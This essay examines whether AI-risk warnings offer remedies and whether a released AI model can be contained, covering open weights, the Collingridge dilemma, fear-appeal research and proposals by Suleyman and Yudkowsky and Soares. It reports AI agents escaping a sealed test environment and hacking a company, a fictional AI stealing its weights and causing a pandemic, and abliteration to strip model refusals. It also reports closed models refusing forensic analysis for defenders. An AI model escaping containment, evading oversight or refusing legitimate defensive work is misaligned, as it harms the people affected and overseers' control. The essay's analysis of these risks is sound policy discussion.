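# AI warnings without remedies, and whether a released technology can be contained

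## The warnings, the spread of AI models and what containment means

Many of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also warn that it could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. A recurring complaint about AI-risk writing, meaning the books, essays, reports and public statements that carry such warnings, is that its writers describe the danger at length but say little about what to do. How much this matters depends partly on whether anybody can regain control of a powerful AI capability after it has been released. Being vague about remedies is a serious fault if nobody can, but acceptable if somebody can, because there will then be time to find remedies later.

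### Who warns, and of what

Fears about AI are of two broad kinds. People might use AI to do terrible things, such as designing a pathogen or crippling a power grid, or AI systems might escape human control and pursue their own goals. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) traces the second fear to the mathematician Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. In May 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but made no proposal. An open letter two months earlier had proposed a voluntary six-month pause in development, but executives of the major AI companies did not support it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023).

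A concrete example of lost control came in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using software tools) had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models for others to download. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents had been hacking through other systems for two months before that without anyone realising. OpenAI called it the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The fullest outside account comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the single week of the attack. Some observers noted that people had switched off some of the models' guardrails for the tests,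 so the episode is weaker evidence about models in ordinary use.

In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), replied publicly that his own figure was higher. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and said that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year.

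Sceptics find much of this overblown. In the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, dismissed the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi" that helps the companies recruit. Other experts quoted in the article thought a takeover of the internet far-fetched because it is so fragmented. The suspicion that warnings of doom are good marketing goes back at least to 2023, when the newspaper's technology columnist, Brian Merchant, voiced it about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Coxon denied that it was a stunt, though he admitted finding it very hard to convey specific scenarios.

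The two camps disagree less about the models of 2026 than they seem to. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, and he thought the worst they could do was damage infrastructure by hacking. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found early signs of abilities relevant to a loss of control, but at levels too low to cause one, and called the risk "unusually ambiguous". Most of the disagreement is therefore about models that do not exist yet.

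### Weights, compute and two ways to offer a model

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, developers start with more or less random weights and run huge quantities of text and other data through it. After each batch, a program adjusts the weights so that the output moves a little closer to the target. Anyone with the trained weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

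Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model. Developers measure a training run's compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, occupies many specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far less compute, and copying its weights is no harder than copying any other very large file. Containment is difficult mostly because models are so much easier to run and copy than to train.

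Developers can offer a model in two ways. One is to keep the model's weights private, as Anthropic does with Claude. Users send requests to computers that run Claude on the company's behalf, and receive only the answers. The company can therefore watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. In September 2026 it reported blocking a request for help with a research proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful.

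The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, compares such a model to a helper that people take home and use as they like. Users can also modify the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, a procedure known as abliteration. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated".

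There are still good reasons to publish weights. Open-weight models tend to be cheaper, and users can adapt them to their own needs. They also help defenders. When Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyze the attackers' code after the July break-in, the leading closed models mistook the work for an attack and refused to help, so the investigators used open-weight models instead. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter that month urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Amodei disputed their claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

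### Containment, restraint, recall and adaptation

News coverage of the July incident used "containment" for the sealed environment that the agents escaped, which is containment of a running program. The word also has a wider sense, which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, popularised in his book *The Coming Wave*. An extract from the book, *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (Suleyman, 2023), describes containment as an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms for controlling a technology, and compares it to guardrails more than to a sealed box. In this wider sense, containment means keeping the ability to limit, slow or stop a technology's development, spread or use. It can be partial, as when a government is able to delay a capability by two years.

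Containment can fail in one sense but not the other. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, but OpenAI still held the models and could stop running them once it noticed. No single company or government can stop everyone's copies of an open-weight model from running.

Restraint is a decision not to develop, or not to deploy, a technology that one could build. Recall is the withdrawal of a released model from everyone who holds a copy. The term comes from consumer goods, where a carmaker that finds a faulty brake can write to the registered owners and ask for the cars back. Nobody has a register of who holds copies of published weights, and people who want the model for its dangerous features have no reason to give it up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that open-weight releases are irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an analysis of policy for open-weight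 models, says that such releases come with "no undo button". A closed model is easy to recall because the developer can stop serving it.

Adaptation means strengthening defences and institutions to reduce the harm a capability can do once many people have it. One example is repairing software flaws before attackers find them. Adaptation takes time. The time available, from a capability's first appearance until it is widely available, is called the adaptation window.

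### Four moments at which someone might exercise control

Take as an example the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help.

Before any model has this ability, control means not building one that does. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, and they depend on a few chip suppliers, so a fairly small number of firms and governments could agree to wait. But they would be giving something up to avoid a harm they cannot yet examine.

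A developer that has trained such a model but not yet released it can test it, keep it in-house, serve it with restrictions or publish the weights. At this stage only the developer controls the model, but that control is only as good as its security, because a thief who copies the weights can use or publish them. An unreleased model can also cause harm. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was still in internal testing at OpenAI.

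Once the weights of that one model are public, its developer has hardly more power over the copies than anyone else. The copies are all of a single known model, which defenders can download and study just as attackers can.

Eventually many actors can build equivalent models of their own. Deleting every copy of the original would then change little. Controls would have to cover every capable developer, or else reduce the harm directly.

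A capability moves through these stages as it spreads from its first developers to many others, who copy it or invent it independently. Different capabilities are at different stages at any given time, and the gap between stages can be short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. Whether it is too late to control AI therefore depends on the capability, and it may be too late for those of last year's models but early for those of next year's.

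### The Collingridge dilemma

The difficulty of choosing when to control a technology is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people need to know that it has or will have them and be able to change it, but that they can seldom do both at once. While the technology is still easy to change, nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", in a passage from the book that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

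His example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Changing the design and use of cars would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see these effects, so many other technologies had grown up around the car that changing it meant changing them too.

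Collingridge thought some control was still possible. Since mistakes are certain and prediction is poor, he advised choosing paths where mistakes can be found quickly and corrected cheaply, and keeping other options open. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that someone who cannot predict anything cannot tell how much flexibility to pay for. He also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because people gain knowledge gradually. For example, the effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

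History gives some support to the milder reading. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, points to civil aviation and nuclear power, where engineers kept the risks of complex systems low even though they could not fully calculate them. Competent organisations ran the limited number of facilities where the risks arose, and nearly everyone accepted the need for strict precautions. He expects most trouble from diffuse technologies with many uses and no clear boundary, including artificial intelligence.

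AI in 2026 fits both of Parson's descriptions, at different stages. The training of frontier models resembles the nuclear case, since a few organisations control a few large installations. Published weights resemble his example of the gene-editing kits that hobbyists could buy for about $200. An open-weight release moves a model from the manageable group into the difficult one in an afternoon. It also removes one form of control, recall, immediately, whereas the car in Collingridge's example took decades to become hard to change, and even then change was expensive but possible.

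His advice also applies rather directly, because a developer can correct a decision to serve a model from its own computers but not a decision to publish the weights. Croy's objection applies too, because keeping the decision correctable has drawbacks. Some of them affect people like the Hugging Face investigators, who needed a model that no company could switch off or make refuse.

### Why the missing remedy matters

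If nobody can undo a release, a remedy must either come before it, through restraint or control over who gets the weights, or consist of adaptation. Parson describes a similar choice about gene-editing kits. Society can intervene earlier in research, he writes, or "give up, ride the wave, and assume it will all be fine". His second option is sarcastic, and it leaves out accepting the spread while building better defences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows for that option. Its priorities for open-weight models include testing for the worst misuse before release and tools for tracing harmful models already in circulation, on the ground that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public.

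This gives a fairly simple test for any warning. Coxon's passes, at least in outline, because he suggested informal deals among American companies to pace their work and a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, both of which would take effect before the dangerous capability exists. He also said that he did not believe the industry was on track to stop a global race. The one-sentence statement of 2023 fails because it calls for priority without naming any measure to prioritize. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who signed it, had told the New York Times that it was "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from using AI for bad things. Suleyman's warning falls in between. He lists properties that make a technology easier or harder to contain, calls regulation necessary but insufficient, and concedes that "no one has such a plan".

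A warning without any proposed measures for before or after a technology's release may still be true. But readers who believe it are left expecting a harm, with no suggested steps to take against it or demand from others.

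## The complaint that warnings about AI come without remedies

People who complain that AI warnings come without remedies mean different things. Some mean that the writer proposes nothing. Others find the proposals too vague to act on or impossible to carry out. Some worry more about readers, who may give up if they hear about a catastrophe but not about anything they could do to help. And some think that good remedies already exist for the harm AI does today, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from them.

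These complaints are not very consistent, since nobody can coherently hold both that there are no remedies and that remedies are already available. When a writer answers the charge of vagueness with a precise and drastic plan, critics usually call the plan unrealistic.

### Warnings that propose nothing

The purest example is a blog post of 1 April 2022, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fools' joke, but Yudkowsky also wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and that survival was "unattainable". According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), his pessimism has hardly changed since. Geoffrey Hinton was gentler, saying at an MIT Technology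 Review conference in May 2023, just after he left Google, that he wished he had a simple solution to offer but did not, and that he was not sure there was one.

The case against such warnings is fairly strong. Anyone who issues a public warning is asking readers to do something, even if only to worry. If Hinton cannot say what to do after half a century in the field, a newspaper reader is unlikely to work it out. A warning without a remedy is also easy to make and hard to criticise, because the writer avoids the most difficult part of the argument. Once somebody suggests a moratorium or a licensing scheme, other people can ask what it would cost, who would enforce it and whether China would join.

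A warning without a remedy may still be true, just as doctors can correctly diagnose Huntington's disease although nobody can cure it. Norman Maier, a psychologist who studied how groups solve problems, advised them to discuss a problem as thoroughly as possible before anyone proposed a solution, because early proposals tend to cut the discussion short. By that reasoning, a writer in 2014, when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was published, could reasonably describe the danger and leave the solutions for later. But Maier's advice was about the order of a discussion that is supposed to end in a decision, so it is a weaker excuse for offering no remedies twelve years later.

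Whether a warning needs to come with a remedy depends on its purpose. Hinton's warning was useful to anyone who could look for a solution, such as a government with a research budget, because an unsolved problem is a reason to fund research. He is also an expert on neural networks, not treaties, and there is no particular reason to expect the person who spots a danger to know how to avert it. Yudkowsky's post is harder to defend as a guide to action because it told readers not to expect the search for a solution to succeed.

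Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and one of the best-known sceptics about AI doom, attacks warnings that do come with remedies. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had written about the risks of AI and then listed five ways people would manage them. Pinker (2019) writes in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* that the list looked to him like five reasons why the fears were ill-conceived. He calls this a two-step, in which writers imagine an outlandish technology without safeguards and then announce that it must have them. He argues that nobody would build a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, and that even his food processor has a safety guard.

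By Pinker's reasoning, a warning about AI is useless if it comes without a remedy and unnecessary if it comes with one. The weak point is his assumption that people who can build a safeguard will do so in time. OpenAI did put a sealed environment around its agents in July 2026, but the agents got out.

In September 2026 Pinker wrote an open letter to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had challenged him to a debate. According to a summary on a Chinese technology site, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release products so recklessly. He still thinks that doom scenarios do not help. He favours careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control, which most of the people he criticises would also support.

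Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI down. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) reports that his estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity range from one in five to one in three. Alexander argues in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation of models has outdone the last and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. So he and Pinker disagree about remedies largely because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

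### Remedies that critics call vague or unworkable

In April 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might be able to copy themselves, and because small groups could use them without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. His remedy was relinquishment, which meant giving up development of the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

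John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid replied that Joy had considered technology in isolation from society. One of their examples was genetically modified food, whose advance had looked unstoppable until public opposition checked it. They meant this as a reason for less alarm, but it also makes relinquishment seem less fanciful, since the protesters were demanding something quite like it and got part of what they wanted without universal agreement.

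Mustafa Suleyman offers a longer list of measures in *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with the journalist Michael Bhaskar. Mitcham and Fuchs (2024), in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI's Wave*, reckon that the book devotes three-fourths of its length to arguing that containment is not possible. Its first chapter has the title "Containment Is Not Possible", and the last two are "Containment Must Be Possible" and "Ten Steps Toward Containment". The ten steps are roughly these:

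1. Spend far more on safety engineering, in "an Apollo program on AI safety and biosafety".
2. Audit the safety measures, to check that they work as intended.
3. Slow development to buy time, perhaps with controls on exports.
4. Get critics to build technology themselves, since oversight frameworks and op-eds achieve too little.
5. Get companies to pursue a public purpose as well as profit.
6. Have governments build technology, set standards and develop their own expertise.
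7. Negotiate international agreements, including an equivalent of the nuclear treaties.
8. Win real support for containment from everyone who works on frontier technologies.
9. Build popular movements for containment.
10. Make all of these fit together, so that each step reinforces the others.

The steps on the list differ greatly in how easily someone could act on them. An official could start drafting export controls now, and an AI company could hire auditors. But nobody in particular is in charge of the culture of technologists, and the tenth step is mostly a wish that the other nine will not interfere with each other. In the fourth step, Suleyman makes a version of the complaint about missing remedies himself. He thinks critics of technology put too much faith in calling for regulation, and he offers his own work as an alternative, since he made ethics and safety part of the founding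 of DeepMind.

Mitcham and Fuchs find the case for danger compelling but call many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". They mainly criticize the proposal for an Apollo programme for AI safety, borrowing the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and raising people out of poverty. A moon landing is extremely hard, but everyone can tell when it has succeeded. An international AI safety programme would involve parties with conflicting interests who do not agree on what success would look like. Mitcham and Fuchs call this a "wicked problem of the highest order" and doubt that money would solve it.

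The reviewers also notice how often Suleyman writes about what "we" must do. The word sometimes means AI researchers, sometimes the West and sometimes all humanity. Suleyman concedes that no such "we" currently exists and proposes to build one, which is the basis of his ninth step. The reviewers ask whether European or American leadership could produce global rules, and whether any international body could detect dangerous AI development and stop it. They suspect him of what he calls pessimism aversion, the habit of looking away from bleak conclusions. But they credit him for the steps on governments and treaties, because the European Parliament and the US Congress had already begun to act along those lines.

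Captain Brad Worley reached a similar verdict in a review for the US Air Force's Air University, also titled *The Coming Wave*, though he thinks Suleyman overstates the threat. He calls most if not all of the ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost involved. That seems too sweeping, since auditing a few companies costs very little next to a global treaty, and Worley does not estimate either cost. He is more convincing when he says that Suleyman weakens his own call for containment by showing how rarely it has worked, with the Ottoman ban on printing in Arabic as one example. He recommends treating the steps as a starting point for further discussion.

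Suleyman spends most of his book on why containment cannot happen and the rest on how to do it. He says that a contradictory attitude is the honest one. A better defence is that he means partial containment. He claims only that people can slow the wave "at least for some period of time and in some areas", which is consistent with believing that nobody can hold it back for good. But if delay is the aim, readers need to know roughly how much delay each step would bring and what its drawbacks would be, and that is hard even to begin estimating for a change of culture.

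Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, propose a specific remedy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The "it" is a superintelligence, which they describe as an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They want an international authority to monitor every cluster of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. Collier points out in *More Was Possible* that frontier training runs were using tens of thousands of chips when the book came out. Yudkowsky and Soares would also outlaw the publication of research into more powerful and efficient AI techniques. International treaties would enforce these rules, backed ultimately by the threat of bombing data centres. Researchers at MIRI have drafted a similar treaty.

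Reviewers who share many of Yudkowsky and Soares's worries still had trouble with their proposed measures. *Book Review*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, calls the measures "draconian", though understandable if the next training run might kill everyone. It says the book spends too little time explaining why policymakers should take these particular measures and why other proposals would fail. It also calls the talk of bombing needlessly shocking, because military force implicitly backs every international agreement. A reader replied in the comments that no one can address everything in 233 pages and that the book's online supplement goes into far more detail.

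Collier, who describes herself as seriously worried about superintelligent AI, has a deeper objection. She writes that mainstream AI safety organisations consider the chip limits impossible to implement and think they would wreck the world economy. She traces the limits to a set of beliefs, including that the danger will come from a single AI that no other system can monitor or counter, and that AI will go very quickly from less capable than humans to far more capable, leaving only one chance to get alignment right. People who expect several competing systems to improve gradually over some years also expect chances to catch mistakes, and they favour different policies. Collier says the book devotes two sentences of its introduction to the idea of a sudden jump and never defends it. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on it, but she disagrees.

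Kraus finds milder remedies in the book's own story. Three chapters describe how a fictional AI called Sable steals its own weights, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus observes that each step would be harder with ordinary precautions, such as better security at AI companies and laboratories, or cheap language models that continuously monitor a more powerful one. He also finds it implausible that governments would still have no meaningful regulation by the time such a system existed. Public alarm could lead to rules, and measures less drastic than a worldwide halt might be worth having, particularly if alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

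Calling a scheme "unworkable" can mean either that it would fail even if governments wanted it or that governments might not want it. States could probably inspect large clusters of chips if they agreed to, since they have inspected one another's nuclear plants for decades. The economic cost and the lack of agreement are more serious objections, and both depend on how much danger people see. A government would accept a damaged economy if it thought extinction nearly certain, but not if it expected several chances to correct its mistakes. Critics who reject the remedy therefore do so largely because they see less danger than those who propose it.

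Milder proposals attract the opposite criticism. In June 2026 a proposal from within the industry described a mechanism to monitor and enforce an optional pause or slowdown. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* called it a "throwaway response to a looming apocalypse" and compared it to a committee's lament as the asteroid falls. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, finds it odd that the forecasters of the AI Futures Project prefer their Plan A, in which humanity builds superintelligence slowly, to a plan in which nobody builds it, ostensibly because the second plan is unrealistic. Writers who revise a proposal to answer one of these criticisms therefore expose it to the other. Both criticisms can be fair, since a proposal may be too weak to avert the danger or too strong for anyone to adopt, but neither is evidence about whether the danger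 is real.

### Alarm and fatalism

Pinker also makes the best-known version of the claim that alarm itself does harm. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he asks why anyone should give up fossil fuels, or press governments to rethink their nuclear weapons, if everyone is doomed. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought that our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked so grim that people had to focus on looking after themselves and those they loved. He complains that few writers on technological risk think about the cumulative effect of "the drumbeat of doom".

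The survey is weak evidence for this. It shows that two beliefs often go together, but warnings may have caused neither, because gloomy people may be more likely to expect a collapse. People can look after their families and still vote for arms control. *A detailed critique of one section*, a rebuttal of that part of Pinker's book, denies that writers on the subject ignore psychology. Its author had already endorsed "conditional optimism", the economist Paul Romer's idea that hope for a good future depends on people working for it. *Enlightened concerns of tomorrow* raises the more basic objection that Pinker offers no way to weigh the psychological harm of a warning against the catastrophe it might help prevent.

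Health communication researchers have studied fear appeals, messages that describe a threat in order to change behaviour, for over seventy years. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that Janis and Feshbach identified three defensive reactions to such messages in 1953. People may stop paying attention, turn on the person warning them and reject the arguments, or avoid the subject by forgetting the message, losing interest or playing down the threat. People who have tried to talk to others about AI and extinction will recognise these reactions.

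The most widely used theory of when this happens is the extended parallel process model of Kim Witte, a communication researcher. According to the model, people who receive a warning first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they become afraid and then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they can take it. People who judge efficacy to be high act to control the danger, while those who judge it to be low try to control their fear through denial, avoidance or resentment of the message. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* calls these two responses danger control and fear control.

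On an anti-smoking poster, a photograph of a diseased lung raises the threat, and a phone number for help with quitting raises efficacy. Witte's model predicts that the photograph alone will lead some smokers to look away. If the model holds for AI, a vivid account of extinction that gives readers nothing to do should produce the avoidance that Pinker fears.

The evidence supports part of this. According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, an early meta-analysis by Witte and Allen found that fear appeals could change behaviour, at least when people believed they could protect themselves. In 2015 Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people, from experiments that compared fear appeals with milder messages or none. On average, the fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 of a standard deviation, which means the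 average person who saw the frightening message would score higher than about 61% of those who did not. Messages that also told people what they could do had a larger effect. But fear appeals without such advice still had a positive effect on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals reliably backfired. These results suggest that leaving out the remedy makes a warning less persuasive but does not generally paralyse people.

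Kok and colleagues dispute this favourable reading, arguing that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. Their article drew at least seven published comments, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. Fear appeals have also backfired in individual experiments. When Nyhan and colleagues showed people images of sick children to encourage vaccination, belief in the false link between vaccines and autism increased.

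Another weakness is that most studies ask people what they think or intend, which is much easier to change than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got the vaccine.

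These findings are also hard to apply to AI. A vaccination takes ten minutes and protects the person who gets it. The meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals work better for one-off actions like this than for behaviour that people must keep up. Individuals have no similar way to protect themselves from a rogue AI. Any protection would come from governments, companies and large numbers of voters, so readers would have to believe that collective action works and that joining in makes some difference, which is much harder to convey than a telephone number.

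Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that most people "can't do anything at all" to change the course of AI development in a meaningful way. The article describes an attack that may be an extreme result of this powerlessness. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man over a Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The suspect had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted in a forum of the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. A single case proves little, but if the allegations are true, it suggests that people who believe a terrifying warning and see no legitimate way to act on it will not always resign themselves to it.

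Research on AI warnings themselves is still new. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation about AI risk at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk if AI development continues unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and afterwards 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who already knew the subject well changed their views least. The changes are large, but people who attend an evening event on AI and extinction are not typical of the public, and agreeing that something is a priority does not commit anyone to act. AI experts seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave experts articles on AI safety to read and found only a slight increase in concern, too small to distinguish from chance.

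Neither study tracked what people did next or tested whether adding a remedy changes a warning's effect. A fairly simple experiment could do both. Researchers could give two groups the same account of the danger, give one of them a concrete proposal and a way to support it, and then count how many people in each group wrote to a legislator or gave money. Until somebody does this for AI, the claim that alarm without a remedy makes people fatalistic rests on Witte's model and on studies of topics such as smoking and vaccines.

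Perhaps most readers are not frightened at all. Wennerberg thinks safety researchers fail to persuade because they discuss the end of the world so calmly, in charts and careful qualifications. He says someone who really expected a 10% to 50% chance of extinction next year would be out of their mind with fear. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* cites the philosopher Günther Anders, who argued after Hiroshima that people had become able to produce catastrophes they could not imagine. People can at least picture a mushroom cloud when they think of nuclear war, but "loss of control over superintelligence" brings no picture to mind. In Witte's model, these readers never get past the first judgement, and a remedy would have no effect on them because they do not yet feel they need one.

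Nine days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, the New York Times published an editorial that in effect tried to raise readers' sense of efficacy. The headline was about how humanity had avoided apocalypse before, and the editorial cited the control of nuclear weapons as evidence that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". The writer in Prospect calls this a welcome antidote to fatalism but thinks the quoted phrase leaves out most of the difficulty, since a society has to recognise a danger before it can decide anything. The editorial may well have reassured readers that restraint is possible, but it gave them less help with how to achieve it.

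### Distant dangers and present harms

Many critics think that remedies are already available but that people focus on the wrong harms. The science writer Philip Ball argued this in Prospect in the weeks after Coxon's resignation. He lists harms that do not depend on superintelligence, including floods of low-quality content, the theft of intellectual property, data centres' energy use, lost jobs and the growing power of a few companies. He writes that informed people have called for oversight of these harms for years, while the media prefer to cover extinction. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and warns that making rules for a "future fantasy" means giving up on "the hard work of governing the technology in front of us".

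According to *Big bang, low bar*, a 2023 editorial in Nature similarly called for an end to talk of AI doomsday, arguing that "fearmongering narratives" are not constructive. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) contrasts speculation about superintelligence with already observable harms, such as bias and lost jobs, and calls for governments to act on those harms at once. Arc Digital argues that there are proven methods for dealing with disruptive technologies, and that apocalyptic fantasies are a useful distraction for anyone who opposes using those methods.

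This complaint reflects a reasonable worry that time, attention and money are limited. A legislature can pass only so many bills, a newspaper has one front page, and a foundation cannot spend the same money on research into both rogue superintelligence and biased hiring software. AI companies might also welcome a shift in focus from present harms to future ones, because rules about machines that do not exist yet cost them nothing today.

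There is good evidence that existential warnings do not crowd out individual readers' other concerns about AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, headlines about its immediate effects on society, or headlines about its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms. Respondents were also much more worried about the immediate risks than about the existential ones.

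*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical study, reaches a similar conclusion. It breaks the complaint into premises, including the claim that talk of extinction leads politicians to write laws for future systems and neglect current ones, and finds them largely unsupported. Attention to immediate harms had not fallen as people talked more about extinction, and in some cases it had grown.

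*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple story about distracted individuals, but points out that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms. A minister with one AI bill to draft might drop copyright to make room for frontier safety even if no voter had stopped caring about copyright. The complaint is strongest when it concerns institutional decisions like this, which a survey of readers cannot test.

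Distant dangers have also become harder to separate from present ones. When *Humanity in the Age of AI* appeared in December 2025, it could claim that strategic misalignment, in which an AI system works against its developers' aims, had never occurred. The break-in at Hugging Face, a real company, came seven months later. Ball's own list of present risks includes attacks on essential internet services. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously while rejecting the risk of extinction. Independent audits and legal liability would help with all of these risks, whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

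Remedies for one AI harm don't always help with another. A copyright settlement doesn't stop an agent from breaking into a server, and a ban on training larger models doesn't help someone who has already lost a job to a smaller one. Most of the proven remedies also take effect after the harm has occurred. For example, a regulator that finds a hiring tool discriminates can order the company to fix it, and the company can comply because it still runs the tool, but such an order can't reach every copy of an open-weight model.

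## The case that a released AI model cannot be contained

A regulator cannot reach every copy of a published model for much the same reason that nobody can make the world forget how to build a bomb. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom argues that people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

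Nick Bostrom considers it an open question whether the urn of possible inventions holds a black ball, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The argument that a released AI model cannot be contained doesn't require one, because a less harmful technology can also be impossible to take back.

### Leaks and rediscovery

Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if building one had taken only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

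Szilard would have wanted to keep the method secret. But he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Suppose he convinced the US government to ban nuclear physics. Students thrown out of their departments would wonder why, and some would work it out. An opponent of the ban might publish the method in protest, government laboratory employees would let details slip, and spies would carry the secret abroad. Even if none of this happened, scientists in other countries would eventually make the same discovery.

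Containment faces two problems, leaks and rediscovery, and solving one doesn't solve the other. The Soviet Union, for example, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, with help from spies, but Bostrom cites a historian's estimate that it would have needed only another year or two without them.

The best objection also comes from the history of the bomb. The basic physics has been public for decades, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, because fissile material is still hard to produce. Knowledge can spread without the capability spreading if the capability also needs something scarce.

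For AI, the scarce resource is mostly training compute. Someone who downloads a model's weights already has the result of that training, whereas someone who reads a bomb design still has the difficult part to do.

### What the developer loses by publishing weights

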